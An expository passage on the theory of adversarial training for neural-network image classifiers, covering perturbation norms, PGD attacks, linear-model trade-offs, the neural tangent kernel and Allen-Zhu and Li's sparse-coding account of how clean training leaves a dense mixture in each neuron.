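# What Adversarial Training Changes in Neural Network Features: The Theories and Their Assumptions

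## Adversarial training and what it can change in a network

Adversarial training is a way of making neural networks harder to fool. An image classifier that labels nearly all its test photographs correctly will often mislabel one after someone alters the pixels very slightly in a pattern designed to cause an error, even when a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Ordinary or "clean" training uses unaltered examples, while adversarial training uses adversarial examples, which the training program computes anew at each step to fool the current version of the network.

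Theorists agree that adversarial training makes networks more robust, but they disagree about what it does to a network's features, which are roughly the things the network detects in its input. Some of the disagreement is substantive, and some arises because papers define "feature" differently.

### A two-layer network

Most of the proofs concern a network with two layers. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Each neuron in the first layer has a weight vector w, a list of the same length, and computes the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. It then adds a number b, its bias, and outputs the result if that is positive and zero if it is not. This cut-off is the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A negative bias makes a neuron ignore weak matches. The last layer, or readout, multiplies each neuron's output by a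 number a and adds up the products:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(⟨wₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Theorists often freeze the readout so that all the learning happens in the first layer. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for instance, gives half the neurons the same positive readout weight and the other half its negative.

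This example network has two neurons and takes inputs with 10,002 coordinates. An input of class +1 has a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and an input of class −1 has a 1 in the second coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Neuron 1 has weight 1 on the first coordinate, 0 on the second, and 0.002 on each of the other 10,000 (the tail). Neuron 2 has weight 0 on the first coordinate, 1 on the second, and −0.002 on each tail coordinate. Both biases are −0.1, and the network's output f is neuron 1's output minus neuron 2's. On an input of class +1, neuron 1 outputs 0.9 and neuron 2 outputs 0, so f = 0.9. The network classifies every clean input correctly, and the tail weights don't affect its output on these inputs, which are zero in the tail.

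### Perturbations, norms and accuracy

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and the size of δ, measured by a norm, can be at most ε, the perturbation radius. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every coordinate by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so under an ℓ2 limit a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others.

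With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, an attacker can lower the first coordinate and all 10,000 tail coordinates of a class +1 input by 0.05 each. The change in the first coordinate lowers neuron 1 by only 0.05, but the changes in the tail lower it by 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 1, which is enough to bring its output to zero. Neuron 2, whose tail weights are negative, rises from −0.1 to 0.9, and f changes from 0.9 to −0.9. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n coordinates and weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ perturbation can move a neuron by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed.

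In this network, the tails are a serious weakness under the ℓ∞ norm but hardly one under ℓ2. The perturbation just described has a Euclidean length of about 5, five times that of the input. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that fools the network has length 0.68, and deleting both tails would raise that only to 0.71. In a network with many neurons, the tails of different neurons can add up, and then ℓ2 attacks can exploit them too. The usual limits under the two norms also differ widely for real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 of the pixel range. A perturbation that changes every number by that amount has Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

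Clean accuracy is the probability that the sign of f(x) matches the label. Robust accuracy is the probability that the sign of f(x + δ) matches the label for every perturbation δ within a given radius. The two-neuron network has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05.

### The min-max problem and one step of training

Clean training looks for parameters θ (the weights and biases) that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

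minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker's problem, the inner maximization, is to find the most damaging perturbation of one example. The trainer's problem, the outer minimization, is to find parameters for which even that perturbation does little harm. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the trainer runs an attack and uses the perturbation it finds.

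The cheapest attack, which Goodfellow and Shlens devised with Szegedy, uses a single gradient. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each coordinate and then moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The ℓ2 version instead moves a distance ε along the gradient. On the class +1 input above, the ℓ∞ version produces exactly the perturbation that lowers the first coordinate and the tail.

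Training then updates the weights as if the altered input were an ordinary example of class +1. Neuron 1 is inactive on this input, so its weights do not change. Neuron 2 is wrongly active, so gradient descent moves its weight vector away from the altered input. With the standard logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.05, each tail weight of neuron 2 goes from −0.002 to about −0.0002 in one step, and its weight on the first coordinate falls from 0 to about −0.03. An altered input of class −1 changes neuron 1 in the same way. A clean training step on the original inputs would not have changed either neuron's tail weights, because those inputs are zero on the tail coordinates.

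Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that a gradient step computed at the attacked input reduces the outer objective when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks trained with practical attacks, but Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

They used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the radius, takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the radius. Recomputing helps because neurons switch on and off as the input changes. In the two-neuron network, the first gradient is zero in the second coordinate because neuron 2 is inactive on the clean input. Once neuron 2 is active, a second gradient shows that raising that coordinate also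 lowers f, and f falls further, to −0.95. In a narrow band of radii around 0.024, the one-step attack fails and PGD succeeds.

The difference is larger on real data. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large radii, networks trained on one-step examples learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations but had no robustness to PGD. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack can lower it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a classifier for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, that scored 48.4% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

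Results have improved considerably since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models, and the most robust one for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy, averaging 7.6 points below clean-trained networks of the same or a similar design at that radius. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label, so 100% is not a sensible target for robust accuracy.

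### Three meanings of "feature"

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses "feature" to mean a neuron's weight vector. Papers in this tradition also use the word for a direction that the theorist has built into the data, and they say the network has learned that direction when some weight vector aligns with it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. A classifier is then a weighted sum of features, which in a deep network are the outputs of the last layer before the readout. Ilyas et al. judge a feature by how well it predicts the label, with or without an attacker, regardless of how the network computes it.

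The third meaning of "feature" comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies what a network's internal parts do. The outputs of a layer's neurons form a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) treats that point as a sum of directions, one per feature, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the field began treating features as directions rather than single neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes a feature's direction from its activation, the number that multiplies the direction. That number depends on the input, so it is also a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

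The same change can be classified differently under these definitions. Suppose adversarial training removes both tails from the two-neuron network and changes nothing else.

| What one compares | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector of neuron 1 | 1 on the first coordinate, plus the tail | 1 on the first coordinate | Small change: the cosine between old and new is 0.98 |
| Output of neuron 1 under attack (ℓ∞ radius 0.05) | Can fall to 0 on class +1 and rise to 0.95 on class −1 | At least 0.85 on class +1, always 0 on class −1 | Large change: a fragile predictor has become a sturdy one |
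| Directions in activation space for the two classes | Perpendicular, one along each neuron's axis | The same | No change |

Weights can also change a lot without changing what the network computes. If the two neurons swap places, along with their readout values, the network gives the same answer to every input and its neurons compute the same two functions, yet each neuron's weight vector is now almost perpendicular to what it was. Because of this kind of equivalence, comparing two separately trained networks neuron by neuron means very little. This is one reason Allen-Zhu and Li begin adversarial training from a network that has already had clean training, although most practitioners begin from random weights.

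### Five possible changes

The theories describe five things that adversarial training might do:

- Reweighting: the features stay as they are, and only the readout changes how much each one counts.
- Removing a small part: each feature keeps most of its weight vector and loses a minor component that attackers could exploit.
- Replacing: whole fragile features fade and sturdier ones grow instead, as Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove for one kind of artificial data.
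- Separating: neurons that each respond to a blend of several patterns come to respond to one pattern each.
- Reducing overlap: the network gives up some superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that its features interfere less with one another.

The two-neuron example fits the second theory when we look at its weight vectors and the third when we look at its functions, so two theories on this list can both be right about the same network.

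### Why theorists invent their data

Nobody can specify the true features of photographs, so researchers can't check directly whether a trained neuron has learned one cleanly. Gorton and Lewis can measure superposition exactly in toy models, where they know the features, but they have to use a proxy in a real image network. A data model avoids this problem by specifying the features in advance. In the data model that Li and colleagues use, each input starts from one of k cluster centres chosen at random. The centre determines the label, and random noise perturbs the input. A theorist can then follow each weight vector through training and prove where it ends up relative to the centres.

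Such a theorem shows where training very probably ends if the data follow a given rule and the width, learning rate and starting weights lie in given ranges. Although it covers only those cases, it can refute a general claim. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for data in which each input combines a few items from a large dictionary, a network trained only on clean data stays fragile even with unlimited examples. One old explanation for adversarial examples, a shortage of training data, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

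Such a proof is much weaker evidence about any particular real network. It may hold only under extreme conditions. The theorem of Li and colleagues requires an input dimension of at least the order of k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion, ignoring constants. Their own simulation showed the predicted behaviour with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, which suggests that the behaviour does not require such a high dimension. The choice of rule for generating the data is a more serious problem. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that for some simple data, such as well-behaved Gaussian clusters with linear labels, clean training already gives the best possible robustness. A theorist who wants to explain fragility must therefore choose data that produce it, and the proof cannot show that photographs resemble those data. Li and Li regard these data assumptions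 as the main source of the gap between theory and practice.

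## The view that features stay fixed and only their weights change

The simplest theory is that adversarial training only reweights features. This is exactly true of a linear model, whose features are the input coordinates. Theorists can therefore use linear models to calculate precisely what reweighting can achieve on its own. It is less clear how far the theory holds for networks that learn their features.

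### The worst-case error of a linear model

A linear regression predicts a number y as w·x, the inner product of a weight vector and the input. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the error from y − w·x to (y − w·x) − w·δ. The attacker therefore wants w·δ to be as large as possible, with whichever sign makes the existing error worse. The largest value of w·δ over all perturbations of size 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*. With radius ε the attacker can add ε‖w‖* to the size of the error, so

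max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)²

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, because the most damaging perturbation points along w. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the ℓ2 case and bases its analysis on it.

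Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

(y − w·x)² + 2ε·|y − w·x|·‖w‖* + ε²·‖w‖*²

The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the other two penalise large weights. Statisticians often add such penalties on purpose, as in the LASSO, for example, which adds a fixed multiple of the ℓ1 norm and pushes many weights to exactly zero. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) compares the LASSO with ℓ∞ adversarial training. One difference is that the middle term in adversarial training depends on the model's error on each example, so the strength of the penalty depends on the data.

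A two-coordinate example shows the effect. Let y = x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + noise, where x₁, x₂ and the noise are independent standard normal variables. With unlimited data, clean training finds the weights (1, 0.1). Averaged over the data, the worst-case squared error under an ℓ∞ attack is

s² + 2√(2/π)·ε·s·(|w₁| + |w₂|) + ε²·(|w₁| + |w₂|)²

where s² = 1 + (1 − w₁)² + (0.1 − w₂)² is the clean squared error. Minimising this expression, and the matching one for ℓ2, gives these weights:

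| Radius ε | Best weights under ℓ∞ attack | Best weights under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| 0.1 | (0.92, 0.02) | (0.92, 0.09) |
| 0.2 | (0.83, 0) | (0.83, 0.08) |

Under ℓ∞ perturbations, both weights fall by the same amount, and the weight on the weak coordinate, x₂, reaches zero at a radius of about 0.12. An attacker can do the same damage per unit of weight on either coordinate, but x₂ is much less useful for prediction. Under ℓ2 perturbations, both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

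If the labels have no noise, so that y is exactly x₁ + 0.1·x₂, the weights (1, 0.1) remain the best ones for every ℓ∞ radius up to about 0.56, because shrinking them would add more loss from the imperfect fit than it would remove from the perturbation.

### The trade-off between clean and attacked error

Javanmard and his co-authors calculated the tradeoff between clean error and adversarial error for a linear model with independent standard normal inputs and ℓ2 attacks. They proved that no single set of weights minimises both errors, even with unlimited data and computing power. For any balance between the two, the best weights are the true weights multiplied by a factor below 1, so adversarial training in this model shrinks every feature's weight by the same proportion.

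In the case they plot, where the radius is 0.5 and the noise is as strong as the signal, their formulas give the lowest attacked error when the weights are about 0.52 times the true weights. Compared with using the true weights, this raises the clean error by 23% and lowers the attacked error by 14%.

With limited data, the result depends on the number of examples per weight. When there are fewer examples than weights, a moderate amount of adversarial training lowers the clean error as well, because smaller weights reduce overfitting. With ten examples per weight, this benefit almost disappears, and the clean error soon rises with the radius. As the data grow further, adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off. Javanmard and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched their simulations with 1,000 weights.

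### Linear classifiers and Gaussian mixtures

In classification, clean training can do even better. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction has size |w·x|/‖w‖*. The smallest such value over a correctly classified training set is the classifier's margin. Earlier work had shown that when a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, clean gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, which is the most robust one against ℓ2 attacks on the training examples. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that ℓ2 adversarial training, at any radius below that margin, converges to the same classifier. With a suitably chosen radius, the error in direction after T steps shrinks roughly like 1/√T, compared with 1/log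 T for clean training.

Clean and adversarial training can learn different classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose a dataset has two examples, where the class +1 example has a 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in each of 10,000 others, and the class −1 example is its negative. Clean training learns weights proportional to the class +1 example, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of about 0.02 is enough to fool the resulting classifier. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate withstands any perturbation smaller than 1. Adversarial training learns this second classifier at any radius between 0.01 and 1, by the result of Li, Fang and colleagues. Tsipras and co-authors built a well-known example of the same kind, with one strong coordinate and many weak ones.

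The agreement under ℓ2 also extends to new examples if the data form a Gaussian mixture. In this data model an input of class y (+1 or −1) is yμ plus noise, where μ is a fixed vector. If the noise is standard normal in every coordinate, a linear classifier's robust accuracy at ℓ2 radius ε is

Φ(w·μ/‖w‖₂ − ε)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The radius is simply subtracted, so the weights with the best clean accuracy also have the best robust accuracy at every radius.

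Chen, Cao and Gu (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every example in a small training set, including the mislabelled ones, and still have clean and robust error rates close to the share of wrong labels. The result requires the input dimension d to be at least of the order of the square of the number of examples, and the length of μ to grow faster than d^(1/4). Clean training is the special case with training radius zero, and by the same argument it too approaches the optimal error under ℓ2 attacks of fixed radius. In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, both error rates fell towards 10% as d grew when the length of μ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, but eventually rose when it was d^0.2.

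Photographs do not follow this model closely. Earlier work found that overfitting during adversarial training reduces robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues found the same effect on the original images, but it was much milder when they kept only images that fitted a Gaussian mixture well, and it almost disappeared with two classes. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) extended the theory to two-layer networks, again with an assumption about the data.

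### Labels that depend on a few hidden directions

The strongest argument for reweighting in nonlinear networks comes from *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025). In its data model, inputs have many dimensions, but apart from noise, the label depends only on the input's components along a few unknown directions. One example is y = (u·x)², where u is a single unknown direction.

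Let Ux stand for the input's components along the k hidden directions. The theorem compares any predictor f with a simplified version, h(Ux), whose value is the average of f over all inputs with the same Ux. If the label and Ux are together independent of the rest of the input, the simplified version has a worst-case squared error under ℓ2 attack no greater than that of f. A robust predictor therefore never needs any direction beyond those that matter for clean prediction. The proof has three steps:

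1. Restrict the attacker to perturbations along the hidden directions, chosen without knowledge of the rest of the input. This can only reduce the damage to f.
2. Average over the rest of the input. The average squared error of f is at least the squared error of its average prediction, and independence ensures that this average prediction is h at the perturbed point.
3. Lift the restriction. Against h it makes no difference, because h ignores all other directions, and removing the part of a perturbation that lies along them never increases its ℓ2 length.

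This leads to a two-stage algorithm. The first stage trains the first layer on clean examples until enough of its weight vectors lie close to the hidden directions and cover them well. The second stage freezes those vectors, gives the neurons random biases, and trains only the readout on adversarial examples. The hidden directions may be robust or fragile, and the second stage determines how the network uses them.

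The number of examples the second stage needs depends on the radius, the number of hidden directions and the tolerated error, but not on the input dimension d. High dimension mainly affects the first stage, which is ordinary clean training. For normally distributed inputs and labels that are a polynomial in the hidden components, the first stage needs on the order of d examples for one hidden direction and, under an extra condition on the polynomial, d² for several. Ignoring logarithms, the two stages together need on the order of d/t² examples for one direction and d² + d/t² for several, where t depends on the tolerated error. These totals apply when the learned predictor is compared with the best polynomial predictor of a fixed degree. For a broader class of smooth predictors, the dependence on t is worse. In this model, learning a robust predictor takes about as much data as learning an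 accurate one, though Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues do not prove that the second stage's min-max problem is easy to solve.

They also ran small experiments with 100-dimensional inputs, 100 neurons and an ℓ2 radius of 1. Networks that began with clean training had lower error under attack than networks whose layers were all trained adversarially from random weights. This held whether the first layer was then frozen or trained further. Every step used new examples, so the difference cannot come from reusing a small training set.

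The theorem shows that clean features are sufficient, but not that full adversarial training would leave them unchanged. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues list what adversarial training of all layers learns as an open question. The result also needs both of its main conditions. The two-coordinate regression above shows why the attack must be ℓ2. Its only hidden direction is (1, 0.1), but under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.2 the best linear predictor uses (1, 0). Step 3 fails here because removing part of a perturbation can increase its largest coordinate.

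The independence condition fails when another part of the input carries a stronger copy of the signal. Suppose y = x₁ and x₂ = 10·x₁ + standard normal noise. Clean training uses x₁, which predicts y perfectly, but an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 then raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25. The predictor x₂/10 has a clean error of 0.01, and the same attack raises it to only about 0.02, because changing x₂ by 0.5 moves the prediction by 0.05. A network that had learned only x₁ in clean training could not become this robust by changing only its readout. Exact independence is unlikely in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

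### The neural tangent kernel

Another way to study fixed features is to approximate a whole network by a linear model. If the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters. This is a linear model in θ, and its features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), one for each parameter. In a two-layer ReLU network, the features that belong to a neuron's weight vector are the input x multiplied by the neuron's readout weight if the neuron was active at the start, and zero otherwise. Training cannot change which starting neurons respond to which inputs. It can only reweight these features.

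The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their features:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

For an infinitely wide network with a suitable random start and a very small learning rate, the approximation becomes exact and the kernel stays constant throughout training. Researchers call this lazy training.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a model with fixed features can fail badly on their sparse data, in which each input combines a few items from a large dictionary. At a perturbation radius that their adversarially trained two-layer network withstands, the neural tangent kernel has a robust error close to one half, about the same as guessing between the two classes. The same is true of linear classifiers and of polynomials of any constant degree. This holds for any choice of weights, so a better training method would not help.

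A simplified case shows how a linear classifier can be accurate but vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, of which 100 are either 0.1 or −0.1 and the rest are zero, and the label is the sign of their sum. A classifier that adds up all the coordinates is perfectly accurate, but an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.01, spread evenly, shifts the sum by 1, which is about the sum's typical size. A network can instead give each coordinate its own pair of neurons with a threshold of 0.05. The perturbation is then too small to activate the neurons for the zero coordinates, and it shifts the output by at most 0.1, compared with a typical output size of about 0.5. This defence requires neurons that line up with individual dictionary items, so it doesn't work with neurons left at their random starting values.

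The lower bound is compatible with the theorem on hidden directions because the two results assume different features and different data. In the two-stage algorithm, clean training moves the first layer to useful directions before the reweighting begins, whereas the tangent kernel keeps the random starting features. Labels in the sparse model also depend on the whole dictionary, so no small set of directions contains all the relevant information.

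### How the kernel changes in trained networks

In networks of practical width, the kernel changes during training, and researchers can recompute it at each stage to see how the features develop. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) first examined the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks. They split each kernel's prediction into a sum of functions, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of similarities between training images, and treated each function as a feature. On a CIFAR-10 task of telling cars from planes, the leading features looked similar across seven network designs. One seemed to track the dominant colour of an image and another its horizontal edges.

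The features with the largest eigenvalues, which a wide network learns first, tended to be robust. Many later features predicted the class well but failed under a one-step attack. Tsilivis and Kempe tried discarding the fragile features and keeping the rest, but could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. This is evidence against the view that robustness is only a matter of reweighting the features a network has before training, although deleting features is a cruder method than adjusting every weight.

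They then trained a deep convolutional network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with and without adversarial examples at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They measured the kernel's rotation between two points in training as 1 minus the cosine similarity of its matrices at those points. In both cases the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed. It rotated further under adversarial training, but almost stopped changing after a few epochs (passes through the training data). The clean-trained kernel continued to grow, and its final norm was orders of magnitude larger. The 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the adversarially trained kernel. The leading features had therefore changed and also gained weight relative to the others. Adversarial training here seems to have an early phase that changes the features and a longer one that mostly reweights them.

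Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects more directly in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with either clean or adversarial examples at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. They then froze each network's kernel, discarded its predictions, and trained a new linear model on the frozen features using only clean examples. Any difference in robustness between the new models had to come from the features.

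| How the network learned its features | Robust accuracy of the network | Robust accuracy of a new linear model trained on clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | About 0% | 41.4% (± 9.8) |
| Adversarial training | 51.8% (± 0.8) | 55.5% (± 1.8) |

The adversarially trained features gave a more robust model than the clean-trained features did, which reweighting alone cannot explain. The gap was wider in relative terms on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at 27.4% against 14.2%. But the clean-trained features also supported substantial robustness, even though the network that had learned them had almost none. Much of that network's fragility therefore came from how it had combined its features during training.

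Another experiment by Loo and colleagues suggests that the two sets of features are related. They trained a network on clean examples for 50 epochs and then switched to adversarial ones. The kernel moved to a new position, but at the switch it changed slowly compared with the early epochs. They inferred from this that the clean-trained kernel is closer to the adversarially trained one than to the initial random kernel.

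They also found that adversarial training works well on top of a frozen kernel learned by clean training, and they report that a classifier on a fixed kernel can reach 76.1% robust accuracy at radius 4/255. This is the best experimental support for reweighting, but they measured robustness with PGD, so a stronger attack might lower the figure. The linear model also has one feature for every parameter of the network, about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Reweighting that many features allows far more change than retraining a readout with a few hundred inputs per class, so the result does not show that the last-layer features could stay fixed.

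## How ordinary training leaves a small flaw in each feature

Allen-Zhu and Li study networks that learn their features. In their data model, clean training finds almost the right features but adds a small error to each one. The error has almost no effect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit it because nearly the same error appears in every neuron. They argue that adversarial training works mainly by removing this error.

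### Inputs built from a dictionary

The sparse-coding model begins with a dictionary of d directions, M₁ to M_d, each of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. An input is a weighted sum of these directions plus noise:

x = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_dM_d + noise

In symbols, x = Mz + noise, where z is the list of weights, or hidden coordinates. The network receives x but not z. If x were a photograph, one direction might represent an edge at a certain angle and another a patch of fur.

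In each input, only about k of the d hidden coordinates are non-zero ("active"), and k is much smaller than d. Each coordinate is active independently of the others, and an active coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative. Most active coordinates are about 1/√k in size, so the noiseless part of an input has a length of about 1. Each coordinate also has a probability of order 1/d of reaching its maximum size of 1.

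The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden coordinates:

y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩)

Here w* is a fixed list of d numbers, all roughly of size 1. Every dictionary direction therefore matters for some inputs, but only about k of them matter for any one input.

Microsoft Research, where Allen-Zhu worked, describes sparse coding as a widely used model of images and text. Its account of the theory includes CIFAR-10 photographs rebuilt from the first-layer features of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The pictures become greyer as the share of features in use falls from 4.05% to 0.44%. These reconstructions make sparsity a plausible assumption for photographs, but they do not show that the photographs' labels depend on the active features in the way the model requires.

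### Why thresholds make a classifier robust

Because the dictionary directions are perpendicular, the inner product ⟨M_j, x⟩ equals z_j apart from noise. A linear classifier with the weight vector

Mw* = w*₁M₁ + w*₂M₂ + … + w*_dM_d

therefore computes ⟨w*, z⟩ and gets the label right when there is little noise. Its typical output has a size of about 1, since it adds up k terms of about 1/√k with random signs.

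The vector Mw* is about √d long, so a perturbation of length ε along it changes the output by about ε√d. A perturbation of length about 1/√d is therefore enough to change the answer. This is the same weakness as in the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates.

The thresholded network from that example has the general form

g(x) = Σ_j w*_j·[ReLU(⟨M_j, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨M_j, x⟩ − b)], with b = 1/(2√k)

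The threshold b is about half the size of an active coordinate. It screens out small perturbations and also noise spread over all d directions, because little of that noise falls on any one direction.

An attacker whose perturbation has ℓ2 length ε smaller than b can change the output only through the k active coordinates. Spreading the perturbation evenly over them changes the output by at most about ε√k, so changing the answer on a typical input requires a perturbation of length on the order of 1/√k. The thresholded classifier is robust at radii up to nearly that size, which is far larger than 1/√d when k is far smaller than d.

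A two-layer ReLU network can represent this classifier exactly, so the architecture does not force the network to be fragile. However, clean training may not find weights that do this.

### The first phase: each neuron settles on a direction

Allen-Zhu and Li train a network of the same form,

f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ − b_i) − ReLU(−⟨w_i, x⟩ − b_i)]

with a frozen readout and small random starting weights. Each weight vector w_i serves two ReLU units, one for each sign, and it is convenient to call the pair a neuron. The network would match the thresholded classifier if, for every j, one neuron had the weight vector w*_jM_j.

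At the start of training, a neuron's weight vector has a small random component along every dictionary direction. If these components have standard deviation σ and there are a million directions, the largest component will be about 5σ. Suppose the neuron's threshold is 4σ. On a typical input, ⟨w_i, x⟩ has a size of about σ, so the neuron is active on only about one input in 16,000. But when the direction with the 5σ component appears at full strength, the neuron is active about 84% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a direction whose component is only σ.

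Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights w_i only on inputs that activate the neuron. Each such input x moves w_i by a multiple of y·x, towards x if its class y is +1 and away from x if y is −1. Inputs that strongly contain the direction best matched to the neuron nearly always activate it and change its weights, while other inputs do so only by chance.

Because the label agrees with the sign of w*_jz_j more often than not, these updates push the component along M_j towards the sign of w*_j. If the component began with that sign, it grows, the neuron responds to M_j more reliably, and the other components become smaller relative to it. If it began with the opposite sign, it shrinks. The random starting weights therefore determine which neuron learns which direction, and the network needs somewhat more neurons than dictionary directions so that there is a suitable neuron for every direction.

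### The second phase: a dense mixture builds up

Suppose the first phase has worked perfectly and a neuron's weight vector is exactly M_j, with w*_j positive. The neuron is active on inputs where z_j is non-zero, a fraction k/d of all inputs. As training continues, each of these inputs again moves the weights by a multiple of y·x.

These inputs also contain about k − 1 other dictionary directions, which vary from input to input. Each is one term in the sum that determines the label, so it agrees with the label slightly more often than not. If 144 terms of equal size determine the label, any one of them has the same sign as the total about 53% of the time. The effects of these directions therefore don't fully cancel out over many examples, as they would if the directions were unrelated to the label.

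The average update along another direction M_j′ is therefore small but not zero. Across all inputs, the average of y·z_j′ is about w*_j′/d. The neuron is active on only a fraction k/d of inputs, so its average update along M_j′ is about (k/d)·(w*_j′/d). Along M_j itself the average is about 1/d, without the extra factor of k/d, because the neuron is active on exactly the inputs that contain M_j. Apart from constants and the learning rate, one step of training adds

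(1/d)·M_j + (k/d²)·Σ_{j′≠j} w*_j′M_j′

to the weight vector. The other directions each gain about k/d as much as M_j, and after many steps the neuron has approximately the weights

w_i ≈ M_j + Θ(k/d)·Σ_{j′≠j} w*_j′M_j′

where Θ(k/d) means a number of the order of k/d. A neuron with negative w*_j learns −M_j in place of M_j but gets the same sum. This sum, with its coefficient, is the dense mixture. It contains nearly every dictionary direction, each in a tiny amount.

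Apart from one missing term, the mixture points along Mw*, the weight vector of the fragile linear classifier. This is also the direction from the average input of class −1 to the average input of class +1. According to Microsoft Research, the mixture correlates strongly with the average of the inputs and only weakly with any particular one. A single input contains only k of the d dictionary directions, so its cosine with Mw* is only about 1/√d.

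The calculation began with a perfectly pure neuron, so clean training would create the mixture even if someone first set the weights correctly by hand. The mixture is therefore not left over from the random starting weights.

### What Allen-Zhu and Li prove

The theorem on clean training sets k = d^0.36 and lets d grow large. Given enough training examples, a small enough learning rate and random starting weights, the trained network very probably has clean accuracy close to 100%, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at an ℓ2 radius that a network of pure neurons would withstand. A further theorem shows that each neuron has large components along only a few dictionary directions, often just one, and small components along the rest, as in the formula above.

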